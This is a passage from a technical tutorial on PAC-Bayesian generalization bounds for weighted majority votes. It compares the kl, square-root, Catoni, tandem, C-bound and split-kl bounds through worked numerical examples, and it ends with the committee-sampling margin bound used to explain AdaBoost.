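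If the divergence could vary more widely, the user can fix a grid of K values of λ and give each a failure probability of δ/K. The bound then holds for every λ on the grid, with ln(K/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), and the user may pick the best one after seeing the data. Alquier compares a grid of the whole numbers from 1 to n, which adds ln n to the numerator, with a grid of the powers of e in the same range, which adds only about ln(ln n). The second grid has eight values when n = 2,000. Its nearest value to the ideal λ on a logarithmic scale is usually close enough, since it is off by at most a factor of 1.65, which raises the slack by at most 13%.

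| Choice of λ | Slack, equal on all 100 | Slack, equal on 10 | Slack, all on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 349 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.044 |
| Best of 8 powers of e | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| Best of 2,000 whole numbers | 0.051 | 0.057 | 0.062 |

A grid makes the bound worse for all three sets of weights here because the range of useful values is narrow. It helps when the user has no good guess for the divergence, as with a strongly uneven prior or an infinite class.

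### The kl and square-root bounds

The last three steps of the proof work for any f for which we can bound the mean of exp(f). Germain and colleagues use this to recover the most common PAC-Bayesian bounds from one general theorem, and Bastian and colleagues still start from that theorem. Choosing f(h) = n kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) removes λ.

With this choice, we need an upper bound on E_S exp(n kl(L̂(h)‖L(h))) for a single voter h. Under the zero-one loss, the training error is k/n for some whole number k from 0 to n, and the probability of exactly k mistakes is at most exp(−n kl(k/n‖L(h))). To compute the expectation, we multiply each probability by exp(n kl(k/n‖L(h))) and sum over k. The exponentials cancel, so each of the n + 1 terms is at most 1, and the expectation is at most n + 1.

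Most of the terms are much smaller than 1. In 2004, Andreas Maurer used Stirling's approximation to show that the mean is at most 2√n, and at least √n whenever L(h) is strictly between 0 and 1, so the upper limit can be lowered by at most a factor of 2. For n = 2,000, his result reduces the logarithm of the limit from 7.6 to 4.5. The result also holds for losses that take any value between 0 and 1, because replacing such a loss with a coin toss of the same mean can only increase the exponential moment.

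Averaging under π, exchanging the averages and applying Markov's inequality and the change of measure as before gives

E_ρ[ n kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) ] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ).

The function kl is convex in its two arguments together, so by Jensen's inequality the divergence between the two averages is at most the average divergence. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ at once,

kl( E_ρ L̂ ‖ E_ρ L ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

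This is the kl form of the PAC-Bayesian bound, due to Matthias Seeger (2002), with Maurer's improved constant. It bounds E_ρ L implicitly. The upper limit on E_ρ L is the largest p for which kl(E_ρ L̂‖p) is at most the right-hand side. This p has no closed-form expression, but bisection finds it quickly.

Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², gives a weaker but explicit bound:

E_ρ L ≤ E_ρ L̂ + √( ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) ).

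This is the square-root form, usually credited to McAllester. His 1999 version had larger constants, with ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8 in place of ln(2√n/δ) and 2n − 1 in place of 2n. For the 100 stumps with equal weights, his version gives a slack of 0.087 and the modern one gives 0.043. Fixing λ at 349 gives 0.030, so the square-root form, though convenient because it has no λ, is noticeably looser.

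The Jensen step can also lose information. Suppose that on every example, exactly a quarter of the prior weight is on voters that err. If the teacher keeps the prior weights, the average training error is 0.25 on every sample and equals the average expected loss. The kl form still gives a bound of 0.289, because it uses only the average training error and doesn't account for how little that error varies. Seldin makes the same criticism of the kl inequality for any loss that often takes values strictly between 0 and 1.

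### Low error rates

Pinsker's inequality discards most of the advantage of the kl form when errors are rare. A refined version keeps it. If p > q, then

kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)² / (2p).

The denominator makes the right-hand side large when p is small, so a given divergence leaves less room between p and q. Write B for the right-hand side of the kl form, (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/n. Solving the refined inequality for p gives

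E_ρ L ≤ E_ρ L̂ + √( 2B E_ρ L̂ ) + 2B.

When the average training error is zero, the square root vanishes and the slack shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

Take a divergence of zero in the running example, so that B = 7.49/2,000 = 0.0037. If the average training error is 0.01, the refined bound is

0.01 + 0.0087 + 0.0075 = 0.026,

while the square-root form gives 0.01 + 0.043 = 0.053. Solving the kl form numerically gives 0.021. The comparison changes with the training error:

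| Average training error | Square-root form | Refined Pinsker | kl form, solved numerically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.053 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| 0.10 | 0.143 | 0.135 | 0.128 |
| 0.25 | 0.293 | 0.301 | 0.289 |

The numerical solution always gives the lowest bound, since both explicit formulas are relaxations of it. Above a training error of about 0.17, the refined formula gives a looser bound than the ordinary square root.

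Seldin derives another explicit bound from the refined inequality. For all η between 0 and 2,

E_ρ L ≤ E_ρ L̂ / (1 − η/2) + B / ( η(1 − η/2) ).

The parameter η plays a role similar to λ, but the user may tune it on the sample. The kl form holds for all ρ with probability at least 1 − δ, and it implies this bound for every η by algebra alone. In the example with a training error of 0.01, the best value is η = 0.57, which gives a bound of 0.023.

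Catoni found a way to handle low error rates without the term ln(2√n). Fix λ in advance, write a = λ/n, and choose

f(h) = −n ln( 1 − (1 − exp(−a)) L(h) ) − λL̂(h).

With the zero-one loss, exp(−λL̂(h)) is a product of n independent factors. Each factor is exp(−a) if the voter errs and 1 if it doesn't, so its mean is 1 − (1 − exp(−a))L(h). The two parts of f therefore cancel exactly, and the mean of exp(f) is 1. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the result is

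E_ρ L ≤ ( 1 − exp( −(λE_ρ L̂ + KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ) / ( 1 − exp(−λ/n) ).

With λ = 1,000, a training error of 0.01 and a divergence of zero, this bound gives 0.016, lower than the kl form's 0.021. But the user must guess a good λ beforehand. If the training error turns out to be 0.25, the same λ gives 0.302, higher than the kl form's 0.289.

### Comparison with the averaged union bound

Seldin describes the change of measure as tighter than the union bound. That is true of the inequality itself, but the final bounds derived from it can be either tighter or looser than those derived from the union bound.

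Under a uniform prior, KL(ρ‖π) = ln M − H(ρ). The numerators inside the square roots are then:

- averaged union bound: ln(M/δ)
- square-root PAC-Bayesian bound: ln(M/δ) − H(ρ) + ln(2√n)

The PAC-Bayesian bound subtracts the entropy H(ρ) from the class-size term and adds ln(2√n). It is lower than the class-size bound only if H(ρ) > ln(2√n), that is, if the effective number of voters, exp(H(ρ)), exceeds 2√n. With 2,000 examples the threshold is about 89, so the weights must be spread almost evenly over the 100 stumps.

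| Weights | Effective number | Union bound slack | Square-root PAC-Bayesian slack | Slack with λ fixed at 349 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all 100 | 100 | 0.0436 | 0.0433 | 0.0304 |
| Equal on 10 | 10 | 0.0436 | 0.0495 | 0.0370 |
| All on one | 1 | 0.0436 | 0.0550 | 0.0436 |

With equal weights, the entropy is 4.61 and the extra term is 4.49, so the square-root form gives a slightly tighter bound. With ten equally weighted voters, the entropy is only 2.30 and the extra term is still 4.49, so the bound is looser. With one voter, the entropy is zero and nothing offsets the extra term.

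The threshold also rises with the sample size. With 2,500 examples or more, 2√n is at least 100, so the square-root form is never tighter than the union bound for 100 voters, whatever their weights. An uneven prior doesn't change the threshold, because the averaged Occam's razor bound always contains KL(ρ‖π) + H(ρ) where the PAC-Bayesian bound contains KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n).

The threshold stays the same if both bounds use kl. For one fixed voter, kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) is at most ln(1/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that L̂(h) is below L(h). This bound has no ln(2√n) term because a direct argument avoids the exponential moment. Applying it to each voter through a union bound and then averaging gives a kl bound with numerator KL(ρ‖π) + H(ρ) + ln(1/δ). Seldin points out that the PAC-Bayesian proof can't use the direct argument because that proof needs the mean of the exponential.

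When a PAC-Bayesian bound is tighter than a union bound, the gain may come from kl rather than from PAC-Bayes. For a single stump with a training error of 0.01, the PAC-Bayesian kl bound is 0.025, while the union bound is 0.054 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.021 with kl.

Three changes lower the threshold. The first is a sharper constant. Seldin's proof of Maurer's result derives an upper bound of about 2 + √(πn/2) as an intermediate step. For n = 2,000 this is 58, and using it directly lowers the threshold from 89 to 58. Sharpening the constant further cannot lower the threshold below 45, because Maurer also proves a lower bound of √n.

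Fixing λ in advance has a much larger effect. With λ = √(8n ln(M/δ)), the fixed-λ slack is exactly

√( ln(M/δ)/(2n) ) − H(ρ)/λ,

which is the union bound's slack minus a saving for entropy. It is never worse than the union bound, and it is better as soon as the weights cover more than one voter. The threshold is therefore 1. Catoni's bound for low error rates has the same advantage over a union bound built from the same exponential moment with the same λ.

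A grid of λ values gives a threshold in between. With the eight powers of e, ten equally weighted voters give a slack of 0.0435, almost the same as the union bound's 0.0436, so the threshold is close to ten.

### Large and infinite classes

The union bound's slack grows with the number of voters even if the user makes only a coarse choice among them. The PAC-Bayesian slack depends on the share of the prior that the weights leave behind. Suppose ρ keeps the prior's proportions on some subset A of the class and gives the rest no weight. Then ρ(h)/π(h) = 1/π(A) on the subset, and

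KL(ρ‖π) = ln( 1/π(A) ).

Keeping ten of 100 equally weighted stumps gives a divergence of ln 10, and so does keeping 100,000 of a million. So the square-root PAC-Bayesian slack is 0.0495 for both classes, while the union bound's slack rises from 0.044 for the smaller class to 0.065 for the larger one.

Using a distribution also handles duplicate voters. If the 100 stumps form ten groups of ten with identical predictions, the teacher can divide the weight equally within the best group. The divergence is then ln 10, the same as for one voter in a class of ten. With λ fixed at 349, the slack is 0.037, close to the 0.036 from a union bound over the ten groups. The teacher doesn't have to count the groups to get this result.

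The same formulas hold when the class is a continuum. Instead of 100 thresholds, the teacher could allow every real number t and use a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 10 as the prior. A union bound over single thresholds is impossible here, because each has a prior probability of zero. But the divergence between two normal distributions is finite. If the prior has mean m₀ and standard deviation σ, and the posterior has mean m and standard deviation s, then

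KL(ρ‖π) = (m − m₀)²/(2σ²) + (1/2)( s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1 ).

For a posterior with mean 63 and standard deviation 2, the KL divergence from the prior is 0.045 + 1.129 = 1.17, and the square-root form of the PAC-Bayesian bound has a slack of 0.047. The VC bound for the class of all thresholds has a larger slack, 0.083, but it covers every threshold, while the PAC-Bayesian bound covers only the average over the posterior.

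With d parameters that have independent normal distributions, the divergence is the sum of d such terms. Alquier sets s = σ/√n and finds that this sum is at most the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ², plus (d/2) ln n. So a prior over an infinite class replaces the infinite count with a penalty that still grows with the number of free parameters and depends on how precisely the user fixes each one.

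Narrowing the posterior for the threshold increases the divergence. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is 4.15, and with 0.001 it is 8.76. Each tenfold reduction in the standard deviation adds about ln 10, so the divergence grows without limit as the posterior shrinks to a single threshold.

*Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (Frey, Zhu and Gastpar, 2026) gives an example in which no fixed prior gives a useful bound. The learning algorithm receives numbers from a normal distribution and outputs their average. A fixed prior can give positive probability to at most countably many individual outputs, and the sample average is one of these with probability zero. The divergence is therefore infinite for almost every sample. The paper obtains a finite bound by dividing the sample into blocks, but this bounds the average gap over all samples, rather than the gap for a single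 sample with high probability. It also proves that a comparable high-probability bound is impossible in general. A weighted vote over a finite class avoids the problem if every voter has a positive prior weight, because the divergence is then at most the logarithm of 1 over the smallest prior weight.

Voters that keep their prior weight add nothing to the divergence, because ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) is zero for them. Suppose the teacher starts with equal weights on the 100 stumps and moves all of one stump's weight to another. One weight rises from 0.01 to 0.02, another falls to zero, and the other 98 stay the same. The divergence is 0.02 ln 2, or 0.014, and with λ fixed at 349 it adds only 0.00004 to the slack. Seldin compares the VC bound to a buffet where customers pay at the entrance, and the PAC-Bayesian bound to a restaurant where they pay for the dishes they took when they leave.

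## From the average voter to the vote

The PAC-Bayesian bound limits E_ρ L, the expected loss of the randomized classifier, which is the mean of the error weight W. The vote's error rate, however, depends on how often W is at least 1/2. The bounds below all connect the two by replacing the step function that equals 1 when W is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise with a simpler function of W that never lies below it. The mean of the simpler function is then an upper bound on the vote's error rate.

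### The factor-two bound

The simplest choice is the straight line 2W. It is at least 1 when W is at least 1/2, and it is never negative. Taking means gives

P(vote errs) ≤ P(W ≥ 1/2) ≤ 2 E_ρ L.

The first step holds for any number of labels, and the second is Markov's inequality. Wu, Masegosa and colleagues note in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021) that the result is old enough that John Langford and John Shawe-Taylor called it "the folk theorem" in 2002.

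The line meets the step function only at W = 0 and W = 1/2, so the bound is exact only when W takes no other values. In the earlier example of a vote with twice the error rate of the randomized classifier, W is 0.5 on 40% of examples and 0 on the rest. This happens when half of the voters are wrong on the same 40% of inputs and the other half are never wrong. The ratio stays close to 2 even without ties. If 51 of 101 equally weighted voters are wrong on the same 40% of inputs and the other 50 are never wrong, the vote is wrong on 40% of inputs, and the average loss is 0.4 × 51/101 = 0.202. So no factor smaller than 2 can work for every vote.

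This worst case occurs only when the voters' errors fall on the same inputs and the wrong side barely wins on each of them. If either condition fails, the mean of 2W exceeds the vote's error rate. An input on which every voter is wrong contributes 2 to that mean, although the vote makes only one error there, and an input with W = 0.2 contributes 0.4, although the vote is right. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020) observe in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* that in practice the vote usually does better than the randomized classifier, not twice as badly.

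### Counting the errors that voters share

To do better, we need to know whether voters are wrong on the same inputs. Draw two voters independently according to the weights, possibly the same voter twice. On an example with error weight W, each is wrong with probability W, so both are wrong with probability W². The mean of W² over new examples is the tandem loss T:

T = E[W²] = sum over h and h′ of ρ(h)ρ(h′)L(h, h′),

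where L(h, h′) is the probability that h and h′ are both wrong on the same new example. Germain and colleagues call this quantity the joint error.

The parabola 4W² also never lies below the step function, so

P(vote errs) ≤ 4T.

This is Markov's inequality applied to W² with threshold 1/4. The parabola lies below the line 2W when W is between 0 and 1/2, and above it when W is greater than 1/2. The tandem bound is therefore better than the factor-two bound when most errors come from outvoted minorities, and worse when the voters tend to be wrong together.

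With two labels, a simple formula relates the tandem loss to the disagreement D, the probability that two voters drawn by weight give different labels. Two voters disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other right, which has probability 2W(1 − W). Since W² = W − W(1 − W), taking means gives

T = E_ρ L − D/2.

For a given average loss, more disagreement means fewer shared errors. By the same formula, the tandem bound equals 4 E_ρ L − 2D, and D can be estimated without labels. With three or more labels, two voters can both be wrong and still disagree. The formula's right-hand side can then be smaller than T, so it can't replace T in an upper bound.

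### The C-bound

The parabola 4W² has its lowest point at W = 0. If W is usually near 0.3, a parabola with its lowest point near 0.3 would have a smaller mean. For any μ below 1/2, the function

(W − μ)² / (1/2 − μ)²

is at least 1 whenever W is at least 1/2, and it is never negative. So its mean is also an upper bound on the vote's error rate:

P(vote errs) ≤ ( Var(W) + (E_ρ L − μ)² ) / (1/2 − μ)².

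Here Var(W) = T − (E_ρ L)² is the variance of the error weight. When E_ρ L is below one half, the right-hand side is smallest at

μ = E_ρ L − Var(W) / (1/2 − E_ρ L).

Substituting this value gives the C-bound:

P(vote errs) ≤ Var(W) / ( Var(W) + (1/2 − E_ρ L)² ).

This is the Chebyshev-Cantelli inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, applied to W. Wu and colleagues introduced the derivation through μ. Alexandre Lacasse and colleagues brought the bound into PAC-Bayesian work in 2006. In *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021), Viallard, Germain and colleagues trace the bound to Leo Breiman's paper on random forests.

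The table compares the functions, using μ = 0.29 for the shifted parabola:

| W | Step function | 2W | 4W² | Shifted parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.91 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 4.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11.43 |

The shifted parabola is very low near W = 0.29 and very high far from it, so it helps only if W varies little from one example to the next. For the perfect vote with W always at 0.49, the variance and the C-bound are both zero, while the factor-two bound is 0.98 and the tandem bound is 0.96.

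With two labels, the margin is 1 − 2W, and the C-bound becomes

1 − (1 − 2 E_ρ L)² / (1 − 2D).

This bound falls when the voters become more accurate on average or disagree more, whereas the factor-two bound depends only on their average accuracy.

### An example with 101 voters

Take 101 equally weighted voters and two labels. Each voter is wrong on 30% of new examples, independently of the others. The average loss is 0.3, so the factor-two bound is 0.60. The variance of W is 0.3 × 0.7/101 = 0.00208, and the tandem loss is

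T = 0.3² + 0.00208 = 0.0921,

which gives a tandem bound of 0.37. The C-bound is

0.00208 / (0.00208 + 0.2²) = 0.049.

The vote errs when at least 51 of the 101 voters are wrong. Under the binomial distribution, this has a probability of 0.000013, so even the C-bound is nearly 4,000 times the vote's actual error rate.

Adding voters doesn't change the factor-two bound, and it lowers the tandem bound only towards 4 × 0.3² = 0.36. The C-bound goes to zero, roughly in proportion to 1/M, and is 0.005 with 1,001 voters. Germain and colleagues prove that it also goes to zero when the errors of different voters are negatively correlated, as long as the average loss stays clearly below one half. But the true error falls exponentially. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the 101 voters instead of to examples, gives exp(−2 × 101 × 0.2²) = 0.0003, which is much closer to the true error but requires fully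 independent errors.

Now suppose that the 101 voters always make the same errors. The vote is then no better than a single voter, and W is 1 on 30% of examples and 0 on the rest. The order of the bounds changes:

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Tandem loss | 0.092 | 0.30 |
| Disagreement | 0.416 | 0 |
| Factor-two bound | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Tandem bound | 0.37 | 1.20 |
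| C-bound | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| True error of the vote | 0.000013 | 0.30 |

The factor-two bound is the same in both columns because it depends only on the average loss. When the voters make identical errors, it is the lowest of the three bounds, and the tandem bound is vacuous.

Even weak correlation has a large effect on the C-bound. If the errors of every pair of voters have a correlation of 0.1, the C-bound rises from 0.05 to 0.36 and the tandem bound from 0.37 to 0.45.

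### Which bound is lowest

Viallard and colleagues combine earlier results into a theorem that orders the bounds. For two labels and an average loss below one half:

- If E_ρ L ≤ D, then C-bound ≤ 4T ≤ 2 E_ρ L.
- If E_ρ L > D, then 2 E_ρ L ≤ C-bound ≤ 4T.

The C-bound is never larger than the tandem bound because it uses the best value of μ, while the tandem bound uses μ = 0. The tandem bound is at most the factor-two bound exactly when T ≤ E_ρ L/2. Since T = E_ρ L − D/2, this condition is equivalent to E_ρ L ≤ D.

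That leaves the comparison between the C-bound and the factor-two bound. Written with the tandem loss, the C-bound is at most 2 E_ρ L when

T − (E_ρ L)² ≤ 2 E_ρ L ( T − E_ρ L + 1/4 ).

Collecting the terms with T gives

T(1 − 2 E_ρ L) ≤ (E_ρ L/2)(1 − 2 E_ρ L).

The common factor is positive when the average loss is below one half, so the condition is again T ≤ E_ρ L/2. When T equals E_ρ L/2, the best μ is zero and all three bounds are equal. With more than two labels, the same ordering holds if this condition on T replaces the one on D.

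In the example, the order of the bounds changes at T = 0.15, where every bound equals 0.60 and the errors of any two voters have a correlation of about 0.28. More accurate voters can be more correlated before the order changes. For a large number of equally weighted voters with the same error rate p, the order changes at a correlation of about (1/2 − p)/(1 − p), which is 0.44 for voters that are wrong 10% of the time and 0.17 for voters that are wrong 40% of the time.

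When the C-bound is the lowest, it is the best possible bound that uses only the average loss and the tandem loss. Germain and colleagues prove this by constructing a distribution of margins for which it is exact. For the 101 independent voters, the matching distribution has W = 0.5 on 4.9% of examples and W = 0.29 on the rest. A vote with these error weights has the same average loss and tandem loss as the independent voters, but its error rate is 0.049, compared with 0.000013 for theirs.

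When the average loss exceeds the disagreement, none of the three bounds is the best possible. The function 3W − 2W² is also at least as large as the step function for W between 0 and 1, so its mean, 3 E_ρ L − 2T, is another upper bound on the vote's error rate. With two labels, this bound equals E_ρ L + D. For the voters with identical errors, it is 0.30, the exact error rate of the vote.

### Computing the bounds from a sample

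So far, we have treated the average loss, the tandem loss and the disagreement as known, but in practice we have to bound them from a sample. The factor-two bound needs only an upper bound on E_ρ L, so we can double any PAC-Bayesian bound on the randomized classifier.

For the tandem loss, we apply PAC-Bayes to pairs of voters. Each pair is either wrong together on an example or not, so its loss is 0 or 1 and the kl form applies directly. The prior for a pair (h, h′) is π(h)π(h′), and the posterior is ρ(h)ρ(h′). The logarithm of their ratio splits into one term for h and one for h′, and each has mean KL(ρ‖π), so the divergence doubles. If T̂ is the tandem loss on the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ at once,

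kl( T̂ ‖ T ) ≤ ( 2 KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

We find the largest T that satisfies this and multiply it by four. Masegosa and colleagues also apply the explicit bound with the parameter η, which is easier to minimize. The vote's error rate is then at most

4 × [ T̂/(1 − η/2) + ( 2 KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / ( nη(1 − η/2) ) ].

The C-bound can be written in terms of two unknown quantities, the average loss E_ρ L and the disagreement D. One approach is to bound E_ρ L from above and D from below, each with failure probability δ/2, and substitute both limits into the formula. Because the disagreement is an average over pairs of voters, the divergence term in its bound is doubled.

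Another approach, which goes back to Lacasse and colleagues, bounds the tandem loss and the disagreement jointly. With two labels, a pair of voters can be both wrong, split, or both right on an example. The sample gives the frequencies of these three outcomes, and a three-outcome version of kl limits how far they can be from the true probabilities:

kl( T̂, D̂ ‖ T, D ) ≤ ( 2 KL(ρ‖π) + ln((2√n + n)/δ) ) / n.

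The bound is then the largest value of the C-bound over all pairs (T, D) that satisfy this inequality and are possible for some vote.

We can compare these methods on the earlier example of 101 independent voters. Let n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, and suppose the prior and the posterior are both uniform, so the divergence is zero. Suppose also that the sample averages equal their expected values.

| Bound | With known quantities | From 2,000 examples |
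|---|---|---|
| Factor-two | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Tandem | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| C-bound, average loss and disagreement bounded separately | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| C-bound, tandem loss and disagreement bounded jointly | 0.05 | 0.40 |

### Why a better inequality can give a worse bound

When the quantities in the bounds are known, the C-bound is far lower than the tandem bound. When the C-bound's two quantities are estimated separately from 2,000 examples, it is higher, at 0.61 compared with 0.48 for the tandem bound.

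The main reason is that the C-bound divides by 1 − 2D, which is only 0.17 in the example, and this magnifies any uncertainty. Near the true values, the C-bound rises by about 0.10 when the limit on the average loss rises by 0.01, and by about 0.11 when the limit on the disagreement falls by 0.01. A change of 0.01 in the tandem loss changes the tandem bound by only 0.04, and a change of 0.01 in the average loss changes the factor-two bound by 0.02.

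Separate limits also combine values that can't plausibly occur together. The upper limit on the average loss is 0.342 and the lower limit on the disagreement is 0.372. Together they imply a tandem loss of 0.342 − 0.186 = 0.156, but bounding the tandem loss directly from the same sample gives at most 0.12. The joint method excludes such combinations, which lowers the result from 0.61 to 0.40.

With more data, the separately estimated C-bound falls below the tandem bound, restoring the original order at about 7,000 examples in this case. Even with 100,000 examples, the estimated C-bound is 0.18, well above the 0.05 we would get from the exact quantities.

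Viallard and colleagues point out that the problem is especially severe for small samples with an average loss close to one half. If the upper limit on the average loss reaches one half, the bound is 1, no matter how low the C-bound is on the sample. For the perfect vote with W always equal to 0.49, separate estimation needs about 49,000 examples to give a bound below 1.

One disadvantage of the tandem bound, compared with the factor-two bound, is that it doubles the divergence used in estimating the loss. If the weights are spread equally over ten of the 101 voters, the divergence adds 2.3 to the numerator for the average loss and 4.6 for the tandem loss. But the tandem loss is never larger than the average loss, and smaller quantities are easier to bound. With equal weights on all 101 voters, the slack is 0.041 for the average loss and 0.027 for the tandem loss.

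The tandem bound has a further disadvantage when voters train on parts of the same sample. A voter's errors give a fair estimate of its expected loss only on examples that it didn't train on, and estimating a pair's loss requires examples that neither voter trained on. In the random forests that Masegosa and colleagues studied, about a third of the examples are available for each tree but only about a ninth for each pair. Reducing the sample sizes in the example accordingly, from 2,000 to 667 for single voters and 222 for pairs, gives a factor-two bound of 0.74 and a tandem bound of 0.71. The smaller samples remove most of the tandem bound's advantage, which helps explain why the factor-two bound was the lowest on most of their data sets.

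When there are two labels, unlabeled examples can reduce the uncertainty about the disagreement. If we knew D exactly in the example with 2,000 labeled examples, the C-bound would fall from 0.61 to 0.40. The tandem bound gains less. Written as 4 E_ρ L − 2D, it would be 0.53, still higher than the 0.48 from bounding the tandem loss directly, because this form multiplies the larger slack of the average loss by four. As a rule of thumb, Masegosa and colleagues suggest using this form only if the number of unlabeled examples exceeds the square of the number of labeled ones.

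### Keeping the unknown quantities out of the denominator

The form with μ avoids dividing by an unknown quantity. Expanding the square gives

P(vote errs) ≤ ( T − 2μ E_ρ L + μ² ) / (1/2 − μ)².

The denominator now depends only on μ, which the user chooses. We need an upper bound on T, along with a lower bound on E_ρ L if μ is positive or an upper bound on it if μ is negative. The inequality holds with certainty for each μ, so Wu and colleagues can tune μ on the sample without a union bound over its values.

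In the example with 2,000 examples, the best μ falls from 0.29 to 0.04, and the bound is 0.479. This is much better than the 0.61 from separate estimation, but marginally worse than the tandem bound's 0.477. Bounding two quantities means splitting δ between them, which here loosens the bound slightly more than the better inequality tightens it.

Wu and colleagues also replace the two quantities with a single one, the tandem loss with an offset. For a pair of voters on one example, this loss is (1 − μ)² if both are wrong, −μ(1 − μ) if exactly one is wrong, and μ² if both are right. Its average over examples and pairs is the mean of (W − μ)², the numerator of the bound. But the loss takes three values, and the kl form can be loose for losses that take more than two. They therefore derive a PAC-Bayesian version of Bennett's inequality, which gives a tighter bound when the loss has a low variance.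 The variance is also unknown, so they bound it separately, and the method searches over grids of parameters. In their experiments, the resulting bound was usually looser than the plain tandem bound, which they attributed mainly to the union bounds.

Wu and Seldin (2022), in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, traced the looseness to the bound on the variance. To avoid using the variance, their split-kl inequality splits a three-valued loss into its middle value, plus the part above it, minus the part below it. Each part takes only two values, so kl works well for both, with an upper limit for the part above and a lower limit for the part below. For the offset tandem loss with a positive μ and two labels, this amounts to bounding the tandem loss from above and the disagreement from below. In the example, it gives 0.41, close to the 0.40 from the joint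 method. On real data, the new bound was consistently tighter than the Bennett version and about as tight as the plain tandem bound. A second replacement, which uses the observed mean of the squared loss instead of the variance, performed similarly.

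## Margin bounds from sampling a small committee

The tandem bound and the C-bound reduce the error weight W to one or two averages, but the sample also shows how clearly the vote won on each example. The margin measures this. With two labels, it is 1 − 2W, which is 1 when every voter is right, 0 at a tie and −1 when every voter is wrong. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) proved that a vote with mostly large margins on the sample has a low error rate on new data, if the sample is large enough.

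The proof approximates the weighted vote with a small committee of voters drawn at random according to their weights, because a union bound can cover the finitely many committees but not the infinitely many sets of weights. When the vote wins by a clear margin, the committee usually gives the same answer. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality twice, once for the random draw of examples and once for the random draw of voters.

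### The proof

A committee consists of N voters drawn independently from ρ, with repeats allowed, whose votes count equally. With M voters to draw from, there are at most M^N possible committees, whatever ρ is.

On a given example, each drawn voter counts +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The mean of this number is the vote's margin, and the committee's margin is the average of N such draws. The draws lie in an interval of length 2, so by Hoeffding's inequality the committee's margin is above the vote's by θ/2 or more with probability at most

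exp(−2N(θ/2)²/2²) = exp(−Nθ²/8).

The same limit applies to falling below the vote's margin by θ/2 or more. The rest of the proof has three steps.

1. **From the vote to the committee, on new data.** When the vote errs, its margin is at most 0. Either the committee's margin is then at most θ/2, or it is more than θ/2 above the vote's. So the vote's error rate is at most the probability that a random committee has a margin of at most θ/2 on a new example, plus exp(−Nθ²/8).
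2. **From new data to the sample.** For a fixed committee, having a margin of at most θ/2 is an event that either happens on an example or doesn't, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its frequency. A committee's margin can take only N + 1 values, so only N + 1 thresholds matter. A union bound over committees and thresholds gives a slack of √(ln((N+1)M^N/δ)/(2n)).
3. **From the committee back to the vote, on the sample.** When the committee's margin is at most θ/2, either the vote's margin is at most θ, or the committee's is at least θ/2 below it. The second case again has probability at most exp(−Nθ²/8).

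Write L̂_θ for the share of training examples on which the vote's margin is at most θ. To let N depend on the data, give each N a failure probability of δ/(N(N+1)). These add up to δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all weights ρ, all θ > 0 and all N at once,

P(vote errs) ≤ L̂_θ + 2 exp(−Nθ²/8) + √( ( N ln M + ln(N(N+1)²/δ) ) / (2n) ).

The committee exists only in the proof, and the bound is on the vote itself. A larger committee imitates the vote better but makes the union bound more expensive. Schapire and colleagues choose N = (4/θ²) ln(n/ln M), rounded up, which gives

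P(vote errs) ≤ L̂_θ + a term of order √( ( ln M · ln n/θ² + ln(1/δ) ) / n ).

### The size of the slack

Take M = 100, n = 2,000, δ = 0.05 and θ = 0.2. The formula gives committees of 608 voters. The square root is 0.84 and the two sampling terms add 0.10, for a total of 0.94, so the bound is useless even if no training example has a margin below 0.2. Using the best possible N, about 520, lowers the total only to 0.93. With a million examples, the square root is 0.053 and the total is 0.058.

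| Examples | Total slack at θ = 0.2 | Total slack at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.17 | 0.075 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.058 | 0.026 |

A larger θ lowers the slack but raises L̂_θ. The bound holds for every θ at once, so the user can pick the best compromise after seeing the margins.

Schapire and colleagues say that their bounds are so loose that they start to be meaningful only with tens of thousands of training examples. They offer the bounds as a qualitative explanation of how voting methods behave.

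### What the bound explained about boosting

The bound depends on the number of available voters, M, only through ln M, and doesn't depend on how many of them take part in the vote. This mattered because of a puzzle about AdaBoost, the boosting algorithm of Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. AdaBoost trains one rule per round, then puts more weight on the examples that rule got wrong.

Schapire and colleagues ran AdaBoost on a benchmark for recognizing printed capital letters, with decision trees as voters. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds, the vote made no training errors and had a test error of 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds, the trees had more than two million nodes in total, and the test error had dropped to 3.1%. Earlier theory, in which the penalty grows with the number of rounds, predicted that the test error would eventually rise.

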